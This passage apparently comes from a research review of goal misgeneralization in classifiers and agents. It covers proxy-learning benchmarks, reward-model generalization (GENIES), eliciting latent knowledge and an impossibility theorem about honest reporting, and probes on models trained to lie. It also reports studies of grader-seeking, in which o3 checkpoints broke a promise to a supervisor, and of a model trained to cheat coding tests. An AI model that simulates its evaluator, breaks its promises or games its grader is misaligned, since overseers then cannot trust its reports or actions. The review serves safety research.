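Chance on this benchmark is 75% rather than 50%. If both classifiers use the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, for an average of 75%. Two classifiers that are right whenever face and word agree, but guess when they conflict, also average 75%.

Aligned AI compared its own method with DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) had introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis trains a single network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. All heads have to fit the labeled data. On the unlabeled data, the training procedure adds a penalty for the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

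I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

Here a and b are the labels that the two heads give, and the sum covers every combination of labels. The penalty is zero if the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty over a reward for disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of the other's answer would disagree on every picture while using the same feature. An optional extra penalty discourages a head from giving every picture the same label. Finally, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the algorithm keeps the head that gets the most right.

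Lee and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds after removing every mismatched picture from the labeled training set. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Picking the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, so ordinary training had evidently produced much the same rule twice. On the stacked digit-and-vehicle images, with a perfect match between the halves, DivDis scored over 75% and the other methods did no better than chance. A single label was enough to choose the right head.

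Such a network can therefore learn a bird rule that fits all the training labels. But DivDis also learned from unlabeled pictures with mismatched backgrounds, so its success doesn't show that the ordinary networks already had the ability and didn't use it.

The penalty also explains why DivDis depends on the mix rate. Suppose one head reads the word perfectly, the other recognizes the expression perfectly, and the two labels are equally common. If m is the mix rate, the mutual information between the two heads is

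I = log 2 + m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m).

The penalty is 0 at a mix rate of 50%, but 0.37 at 10%. So when there are few conflict items, DivDis penalizes the pair of classifiers it is supposed to find, and the heads can lower the penalty by disagreeing on pictures where face and word match. At a mix rate of 100%, the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.69 because the heads always give opposite answers.

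Aligned AI found that DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports a similar pattern on other data. DivDis recovered both rules when the unlabeled data was balanced, but missed the intended rule when the proxy in that data pointed to the opposite label. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% on HappyFaces at a mix rate of 10%.

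A reader of the announcement objected that HappyFaces tests clustering, not how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. One could sort the unlabeled pictures into four groups by appearance and use the labeled pictures to identify the two groups in which face and word agree. There are then two ways to assign the two labels to the other two groups, which give the two classifiers, one by face and the other by word. Aligned AI replied that it had intended a toy model of a tool that would help engineers notice when features that used to occur together stop doing so in a deployed system.

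The objection seems fair, since the algorithm sees plenty of conflict items before the test. A bigger limitation for studying goal misgeneralization is that HappyFaces measures whether an algorithm can recover both rules, not which one an ordinary classifier adopts. Aligned AI expected a typical network to rely on the word, because it is more prominent than the expression. The score can't confirm this, because a network that uses only the word and one that uses only the expression would both get 75%.

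Researchers from Aligned AI and several universities have since worked on the same problem in both classifiers and agents. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported that an agent using ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") solved the CoinRun problem without any new information about rewards in the changed levels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a set of concepts, all consistent with the training data. So looking for several interpretations of the training data can help with both ambiguous labels and ambiguous rewards. But a shared remedy doesn't tell us whether the rule a classifier adopts predicts the goal an agent would adopt.

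### Choosing the better of two responses

Neither MSGS nor HappyFaces involves a classifier that anyone would use to oversee another AI system. Reward models are such classifiers. A reward model reads an instruction and a response and gives the response a score. Developers use these scores to train other models or to monitor them. Given two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to the first being better is

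P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so choosing between them is classification with two labels.

People can label easy comparisons reliably but may be unable to judge the hardest ones, so developers would like a reward model trained on easy cases to apply the same standard to other cases. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models do this across 69 distribution shifts. Each shift pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. The intended rule is always to prefer the response that follows the instruction.

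Most of the shifts, which Clymer and colleagues call extreme, change the subject, difficulty, language or format without targeting any particular wrong rule. The language model LLaMA-30B handled many of these well. For example, after training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. The remaining shifts test for specific mistakes. In one, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test. In another, the test instructions offer rewards such as $100 for disobeying them.

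To compare results across datasets, Clymer and colleagues use three accuracies, all measured on the target task:

- S is the accuracy of the model after training on the source dataset only.
- T is the "target-tuned capability", the accuracy the model reaches after a little training on the target task itself, with the best of seven methods. It estimates what the model was able to do.
- Z is the accuracy of an untrained baseline, which picks whichever response the original language model finds more probable per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

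Elicitation is S/T, which is meant to be the share of examples the model gets right out of those it can get right. Differential elicitation is (S − Z)/T, which measures how much the training added to what the model did without it.

For example, Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B on code and tested it on science questions with instructions to give a wrong answer. The model scored S = 42.4%, with T = 95.2% and Z = 18.4%. Elicitation was 0.424/0.952 = 0.45, and differential elicitation was (0.424 − 0.184)/0.952 = 0.25.

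Average elicitation was 85% on the extreme shifts but only 53% on the probing ones. The final benchmark, also called GENIES, consists of 15 varied shifts selected from those on which ordinary fine-tuning had generalized poorly. The experimenters then tried methods that read the answer from the network's internal activity. The best of these takes the average difference in activity between good and bad responses and uses it to judge new responses. It was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. Its average differential elicitation was 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48%.

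Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favor responses that resemble the writing of people on the internet. The evidence for this is suggestive. LLaMA-30B's choices matched the more probable response on 70% of the test examples and the correct response on 66%, but 70% is far from consistent use of one rule. If the model had learned in training that more probable responses are better, we would also expect it to choose the more probable response when it is wrong most often after training on data where the more probable response is usually correct. That relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). On most of the shifts, GENIES gives good evidence that the model failed to apply the intended rule, but much weaker evidence about what it did instead.

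The experimenters also mixed some target examples into the training data. For most of the shifts they tried, 6 examples out of 650 completely changed how the model generalized. But the model kept favoring short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the set where the longer response was better, although it fitted all the training data by the end. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized the exceptions before it stopped using the length rule. Adding a fixed share of conflict items, such as the 2% that nearly eliminated the problem in the CoinRun agents, is therefore not a reliable fix.

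### Credit for guessing

S/T equals the share Clymer and colleagues want to measure only if every correct answer comes from an ability. They explicitly assume that a model that classifies an example correctly must be capable of doing so. This assumption fails when there are only two options, because a model can guess correctly. A model that guesses at random has S = 50%, so if T = 90%, its elicitation is 0.56 even though it used no ability. T was usually close to 1, and on such shifts the 53% average for the probing shifts is about what random guessing would give.

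T has the same flaw. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

T = c + (1 − c)/2,

so c = 2T − 1, and an accuracy of 90% corresponds to knowing only 80% of the answers. If we correct both numbers, elicitation becomes

(2S − 1) / (2T − 1).

The corrected figure is 0 for a model that guesses, 1 for a model that does as well as it can, and negative for a model that is wrong more often than chance. On a balanced test, 2S − 1 is the MSGS score. The corrected figure is therefore an MSGS-style score after training on the source data, divided by the score the same model can reach on a control task.

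| Training → test | S | T | S/T | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (hypothetical) | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Code → questions about common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics → rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Code → wrong answers requested | 42.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| Visual puzzles → trick questions | 13.2% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.74 |

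The first four rows range from slight success to slight systematic failure, although they look similar in the S/T column. The last row, which is different in kind, uses trick questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which people tend to give a tempting wrong answer. The model chose wrongly 87% of the time on questions it could answer perfectly after some training, so a lack of skill doesn't easily explain the result.

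Differential elicitation can be even more misleading, because random guessing gets a positive score whenever the baseline Z is below 50%. On the shift from short to long responses, random guessing scored 0.52 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.0. If T was around 95%, both the baseline and the fine-tuned model must have been wrong almost every time, which on this test means choosing the shorter response. In that case, the fine-tuned model scored 0.0 while following a proxy rule nearly perfectly. Differential elicitation was designed to compare training methods by how much they improve on the baseline, and it should not be read as a measure of goal misgeneralization.

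T may also overestimate what a model could do before the extra training. Clymer and colleagues limited that training to 650 examples, but a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, reached 99% on logic puzzles about which of several materials is densest. They suspect it learned a new procedure for solving the puzzles. Shah and colleagues' definition would compare such a result with learning from scratch, but T doesn't include that comparison.

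A target dataset can also contain a shortcut. If the longer response is always better, a model trained on that dataset can get a high T just by preferring long responses. The experimenters removed some of these shortcuts. In tests of sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user instead of answering well, they measured T on a version without the prompts that gave the answer away. But for most datasets, they measured T on the unmodified target data.

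### How strongly a classifier leans on a proxy

MSGS showed that whether a model learns grammar or a surface feature depends a good deal on the surface feature. More recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, extend that design to 37 features of a text, including its language, its tone and whether it contains lies. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on 663 pairs of features that coincided in training, then tested it on texts where those features did not coincide. For example, they trained it to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose.

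For each pair, they averaged the log-odds by which the model favored feature f over feature g on the conflict items. They found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicted the result fairly well:

average log-odds ≈ s_f − s_g.

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one will win. Strengths calculated without a given pair still predicted its winner 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. In a smaller set of tests, reward models trained on data where quality and style were correlated followed the same ranking. A developer who trains a classifier to detect lies therefore has reason to worry about almost any other feature that accompanies the lies in the training data.

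When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs collapsed, and the model gave nearly every input the same label. Such a run would score 0 on MSGS, and it would be a capability failure rather than a compromise between two rules. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward it, much as rewording a request made vision-language models answer by shape more often. The experimenters estimate about an 80% chance that their overall picture is correct, but think that at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not wrong.

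All of this concerns tests whose designers made sure that two particular rules would compete. Older benchmarks are less controlled, and a low score on one of them may have little to do with the proxy it is known for. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty the proxy causes. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rarer combinations of label and proxy, which makes relying on the proxy costly. They then compared how much probability the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

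K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ].

If the group is hard because of the proxy, the reweighted model should do better and K should be well above zero. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was −0.15 for MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs in which "never" is a proxy for contradiction, and −0.47 for NICO++, a set of photographs in varied settings. As a check, Bell and colleagues put the birds from Waterbirds on a plain gray background, and K fell.

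The best of 22 training methods reached only 37.8% accuracy on the worst group of NICO++. The negative K suggests that the photographs are hard, whereas the accuracy alone would suggest heavy reliance on a proxy. The negative K isn't proof, because reweighting may have failed to remove the model's reliance on the proxy. Still, it helps to explain why the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

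K describes a benchmark and a type of model, whereas *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen et al., 2025) examines individual classifiers. The method alters an image to change one classifier's output, then feeds the altered image to other classifiers. For instance, one could alter a picture until a background classifier's output changes, then measure how much a bird classifier's output changes. The method detected proxies that the experimenters had planted, and it found weaker reliance on proxies in classifiers trained to avoid them. It can measure how much a classifier relies on a proxy even when no predicted label changes. However, its accuracy depends on the quality of the alterations, since a change that affects the bird as well as the background would make a sound classifier look biased.

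Each of these methods needs someone to suspect a particular proxy. A classifier can do well on a large shifted test set and still follow a proxy on one recognizable part of it. In large tests, models that are more accurate on ordinary data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. This has seemed to show that proxies are uncommon, because otherwise some models would be expected to gain accuracy on ordinary data by using them and lose it on shifted data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over very different kinds of shifted examples. The paper describes a search of the test data for groups of examples that the average conceals.

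## Models trained to answer truthfully that learn what evaluators would accept

Making a conflict item requires knowing the correct label, which is easy when the proxy is snow or sentence length but much harder when it is the judgment of the people who supply the labels. A model trained on questions with correct answers might learn to report what is true, or what an evaluator would judge to be true. The two rules agree wherever the evaluator is right, so even perfect training labels on those questions can't distinguish them. They differ only on questions that the evaluator would get wrong, which are also the questions that people can't label reliably.

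What evaluators would accept is a more goal-like proxy than snow, because applying it to an unfamiliar question requires a model to work out what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see. The model may do this even though a better answer is available from its internal activity.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem for a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program chooses actions for which those predictions look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine whatever is really happening. The model's internal state may reflect the tampering even though the footage doesn't. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

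In the standard example, a camera films a diamond, and a component called the reporter reads a prediction model's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. For yes-or-no questions, the reporter is a two-label classifier. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts two reporters that training might produce. The "direct translator" reports what the internal state implies about the diamond, while the "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would say. Both answer yes when the diamond is safe. If a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator still answers yes. *ELK Proposal* explains that the human simulator fits the training labels perfectly because it reproduces the process that generated them.

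The center offered prizes for training methods that would favor the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. One family of proposals rewards a reporter if its answers vary with the internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage, then answering as if that were the real one. Another family penalizes a reporter if its internal activity helps a second model predict human judgments. A reporter could avoid that penalty by simulating the human in a scrambled form that the second model can't use. These counterexamples assume that simulating the human is much simpler than translating directly. Nobody has observed training produce such reporters.

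### A weather reporter as a diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent chance variables, decisions, and the utility that training is meant to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides.

The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report with three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃ (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and gives an answer D. The measurements are influenced by whether the sun was shining, Y, which the developers don't observe. They can check an answer about the reported temperature, but not one about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility U.

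A policy specifies how the system answers each combination of report and question. A distribution shift changes how some of the variables arise. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues then define two terms:

- An *agent* is any map from distributions to policies.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if, for each of them, its policy achieves the highest possible expected utility.

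Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", but the utility depends on the real wind. A robustly capable agent would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

They also distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer is the one the agent's model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes be honest and wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, under some technical conditions. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, at least on the training distributions.

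Their definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. An agent trained on distributions S with objective U goal misgeneralizes on new distributions if:

1. it is robustly capable on S with respect to U; and
2. on the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ, but its policies are very poor by the standard of U.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

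Friedl and colleagues summarize their main result as an impossibility theorem. No training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let E be the evaluator's best guess at the answer. Define U as 1 if the agent gives the answer most likely to be true, and 0 otherwise. Define Ũ as 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.
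2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, so the same policies are optimal for U and Ũ there.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution. There, the best answer under U earns nothing under Ũ, and vice versa.
4. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. By step 2, it is also optimal for U in training, so it gets the same feedback as an honest agent.
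5. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 5, from which the conclusion follows almost immediately. A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them.

Real training procedures favor some solutions over others that fit the feedback equally well. If honest reporting were easier to learn than simulating an evaluator, training might reliably produce it even though the feedback never favored it. The one-sentence summary of the theorem omits this condition. The proof shows that a model can generalize dishonestly when the feedback doesn't determine which behavior it learns, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internal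 activity.

A second theorem covers imperfect feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, under technical conditions similar to those of the honesty result. This failure differs from goal misgeneralization because the feedback itself rewards the wrong answers.

### Does the theorem cover classifiers?

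Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. Friedl's team usually models a single decision, the answer, and a single evaluation of it. One of their examples is in effect a classifier that labels pieces of code correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all correct, but the test includes code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The second theorem requires that the decision affect nothing else that matters to the utility. A label in a classification task meets this condition, but a move in CoinRun does not, because it changes what the agent can do next.

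Friedl and colleagues define an agent as any map from distributions to policies, which includes classifiers without an argument for including them. A trained classifier applies the same labeling rule whatever the distribution, so it counts as an agent whose policy never changes. The definition is broad enough to include a bottle cap. Someone who denies that classifiers have goals can therefore accept the whole proof and say that the classifier may learn the wrong function.

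The robust capability condition is harder to satisfy. A system with a fixed rule can't adjust to a jammed wind gauge without being told about the jam, because the same report should get different answers depending on whether the gauge works. But the text of a program can determine whether the program is correct, and when it does, one fixed rule can be optimal for every distribution of programs. If the text also determines what the engineer would say, one fixed rule can be an optimal evaluation simulator too. So an ordinary code classifier could satisfy both conditions for goal misgeneralization.

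A classifier that is perfect in training and gives nonsense labels afterwards could also qualify, because Ũ can be the trivial reward R_f. Friedl and colleagues intend the second condition to exclude mere capability failures, but as written it doesn't. Their definition also omits Shah and colleagues' requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the trivial reward, because its alternative objective, agreeing with the evaluator, is specified in advance.

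### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

Experiments on this problem need questions that an evaluator would get wrong, but the experimenters need the right answers to score the results. They therefore use questions they can answer and withhold some of the labels. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) similarly keeps all examples of tampering out of its trusted training data, because in practice labeling them correctly would require a further check, such as a human inspection, that could also be fooled.

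Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, Bob decides whether two sentences contradict each other by looking only for negations, much like the proxy in MultiNLI.

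The experimenters then tried to recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity when Bob's name was in the prompt. They used probes, which are linear classifiers that take the activity in one layer of the network as input. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are normally the same. As Mallen and colleagues point out, a probe could therefore learn to detect either one. This makes questions on which Alice and Bob disagree conflict items for the probe.

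In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to track the correct answer, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Probes trained on the same labels could therefore learn different rules depending on which layer they read. This is the same ambiguity as in the diamond example's reporter, even though a linear probe would not normally be described as trying to please the model it reads.

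To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They report how much of the gap between an untruthful baseline and a truthful one each method recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, which is about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. A separate test used detectors to find unusual patterns in the probes' outputs, without any labeled examples of Bob's behavior. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

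This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while its internal activity still indicates the right one. It isn't evidence that correct labels lead models to simulate an evaluator, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models to reproduce Bob's mistakes. They also trained the same models to answer correctly for Alice, so training rewarded keeping track of the truth. A model trained only to predict an evaluator's verdict might retain less information about the truth.

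More recent results are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and attached a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. In one version, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution. They tested probes trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, along with methods that use no labels. Performance fell when the distracting feature was prominent, and no method was reliable.

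They also used political statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. These failures are relevant because a character's agreement is fairly close to an evaluator's approval. But the impossibility theorem requires agreement to coincide with truth in training, and here it didn't, because the easy statements about numbers involved no character.

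### Telling a model how lenient its evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues used flawed feedback to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small language model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The task has two labels, although the training used reinforcement learning. If the user was wrong, the model earned a basic reward of 1 for saying "incorrect" and s for saying "correct", where s represented how much the evaluator liked agreement and varied from 0.5 to 1.5.

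If s is spread evenly over that range, its average is 1. A model that isn't given s therefore earns the same on average whether or not it accepts a wrong sum, so training should have little effect on how often it does. The model accepted 47.4% of wrong sums before training and 47.9% after.

Harris and colleagues then described the evaluator's leniency in each training prompt. At test time they described a completely strict evaluator, which the model had never encountered in training. The model accepted only 21.6% of wrong sums on average. That average covers six training runs in which the model learned to use the description and three in which it didn't. The model also accepted wrong sums more often as the described evaluator became more lenient.

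The method deliberately trains a model to give answers that suit the described evaluator, then describes a better evaluator. It shows that a model can adapt its answers to different evaluators even with only two labels. But a simpler rule, such as "accept wrong sums if the stated leniency is high", would produce much the same behavior.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that does what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs instead of the test questions. Their models are language models trained by reinforcement learning, not classifiers, and most of the tests require them to write code or use software tools.

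The experimenters fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If G is the grader, D is the other party and R is how often the model uses style f, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

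A positive result means that the model followed the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe both, because a model given only the grader's preferences may answer as if users share them.

To check the method, the experimenters trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

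They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
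|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the preference it attributed to the grader, even when the preferences were reversed. The tendency to side with the grader over other parties also rose during training across 14 sets of coding tasks. Redwood Research had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That version sided with the grader much more than the original did. On one style choice, its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

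The o3 results come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find grader-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret. Still, if a model's behavior changes greatly when its beliefs about the grader change, that is much more specific evidence of a goal than a low accuracy score.

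Højmark and colleagues introduce their work with two examples of models that are right for the wrong reasons: the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals. But their method can't be applied to the pneumonia classifier, which labels X-rays and can't read documents. There is also no sign that the classifier has beliefs about a grader that could be changed.

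## What a wrong label lacks that a wrong plan has

A classifier can follow a wrong rule consistently, and a little retraining can show that it had most of what it needed to follow the right one. Someone who accepts this may still doubt that classifiers can show goal misgeneralization, on the grounds that a wrong label lacks what makes a wrong goal dangerous. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent that has lost its abilities can only cause accidents, while one that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

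The agents in published examples do several things that a classifier seems unable to do. They find new ways to reach the same goal, learn proxies about actions instead of inputs, pursue for their own sake things that were useful only as a means, and change the conditions they work in. They may also do more harm as their abilities improve.

### New routes and repeated moves

The DeepMind agent that visits colored spheres follows its partner through every world, although the obstacles are randomly generated and each world requires different moves. "Go where the partner goes" therefore describes its behavior much more briefly than a list of its moves would. A classifier is flexible only in what it recognizes. It may detect snow in dim light, on a roof or behind a tree, but it always responds by outputting the label "wolf".

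Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a more capable agent. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to schedule a user's meetings in restaurants, because that is where she likes to meet friends. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. Still pursuing restaurant meetings, the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A classifier that had learned the same proxy would only output the label "restaurant". However, the trained agents in the published game experiments do nothing this inventive. The CoinRun agent does little more than run through a wall that used to be solid.

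That agent's proxy, "move right", is mainly a rule about what to do. It can earn the full reward in training because the same direction works in every level. A classifier's equivalent would be giving the same label every time, which scores only 50% in training with two equally common labels. Training would quickly eliminate such a rule, so a classifier's proxies have to be mostly about its inputs. That makes them easier to look for than "move right", which corresponds to no object on the screen. The agent's critic assigned high value to the end wall instead.

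### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. With k keys and c chests, the most chests it can open is

min(k, c).

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no chest to open. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its final reward for no benefit.

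Langosco and colleagues describe the keys as an instrumental goal, useful only for getting something else. The proxies that classifiers learn aren't instrumental in this sense. Snow accompanies wolves in the training photographs, but it isn't a step toward producing a correct label. A classifier also doesn't collect anything or waste time pursuing a proxy.

The ambiguity in the training data is less specific to agents. Suppose we train a network to predict, from a picture of the maze, whether picking up the nearest key would let the agent open another chest. The answer is always yes in the training mazes, so the network could learn to output "yes" whenever the picture contains a key, and it would often be wrong in the test mazes. The agent faced the same ambiguity in training, but it acted on what it learned.

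Part of the agent's failure was an ordinary recognition mistake. The game shows the keys already collected in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An image classifier could also mistake those icons for keys in the maze, but it would get only one label wrong.

### A forest the agent cut down

In benchmarks for classifiers, the experimenters choose the distribution shift. Shah and colleagues describe two games in which the agent's own behavior causes it.

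In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns a reward for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid. New trees grow more often when there are more trees left. If n trees remain and n is below 10, the chance of a new tree at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

This is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one tree, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave some trees standing. The agent learns continually and its world never resets, so there is no separate test.

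The agent began by moving at random and rarely chopped a tree. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Then it became skilled and destroyed every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in. Its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave trees alone. When the experimenters set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

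A less skilled agent would not have caused this shift. The damage also deprived the agent of the experience it needed to learn better behavior, at least until a tree happened to grow.

In the other game, an agent can cause a shift just by running for longer. The agent must collect apples and avoid monsters, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

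A classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph in a benchmark. In use, a label can affect later images, for instance if a hospital bases treatment on the labels and the treatment changes which patients come back for another scan. A fixed set of test images leaves out this effect, so accuracy on those images can't measure it.

### Worse than doing nothing

The sphere-visiting agent is the clearest evidence that competence can make a failure worse. Shah and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1. The trained agent followed a misleading partner, which they call an "anti-expert", to the wrong spheres, lost reward at each one, and ended far below zero.

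The agent's inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Nobody had designed the agent to fail in this way or rewarded it for following its partner, but its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have encouraged it to rely on the partner.

A classifier has less room to do worse than random. Its accuracy can't fall below 0%, which is 50 percentage points below chance with two equally common labels but only 0.1 points below chance with 1,000. The training penalty, −log p, has no upper limit, but it depends only on p, the probability the classifier gave the correct label, which may have little to do with how much damage the mistake caused.

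A classifier can also get worse by getting better at the wrong thing. Suppose it labels birds by the background and recognizes the background correctly in a share q of pictures. If there are two labels, its accuracy on conflict items is

1 − q.

If q rises from 60% to 99%, accuracy falls from 40% to 1%. Classifiers, like agents, can therefore do more harm as they become more capable, but this classifier's harm stops growing when q reaches 100%.

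A wrong action can also reduce the rewards available later. An agent that chops down the last tree loses the reward from every tree that would have grown afterward. A classifier that mislabels a tenth of its inputs makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 pictures, but none of them makes the next picture harder to classify. Accuracy also gives every wrong label the same weight, whether the classifier missed a tumor or misidentified a carton.

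### Rare levels and rare photographs

These differences mostly concern what happens after a system has learned the wrong goal. Agents and classifiers seem to learn wrong goals in much the same way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning in classifiers, but with the shortcut in the reward function instead of the policy. Its main argument still applies to classifiers almost unchanged.

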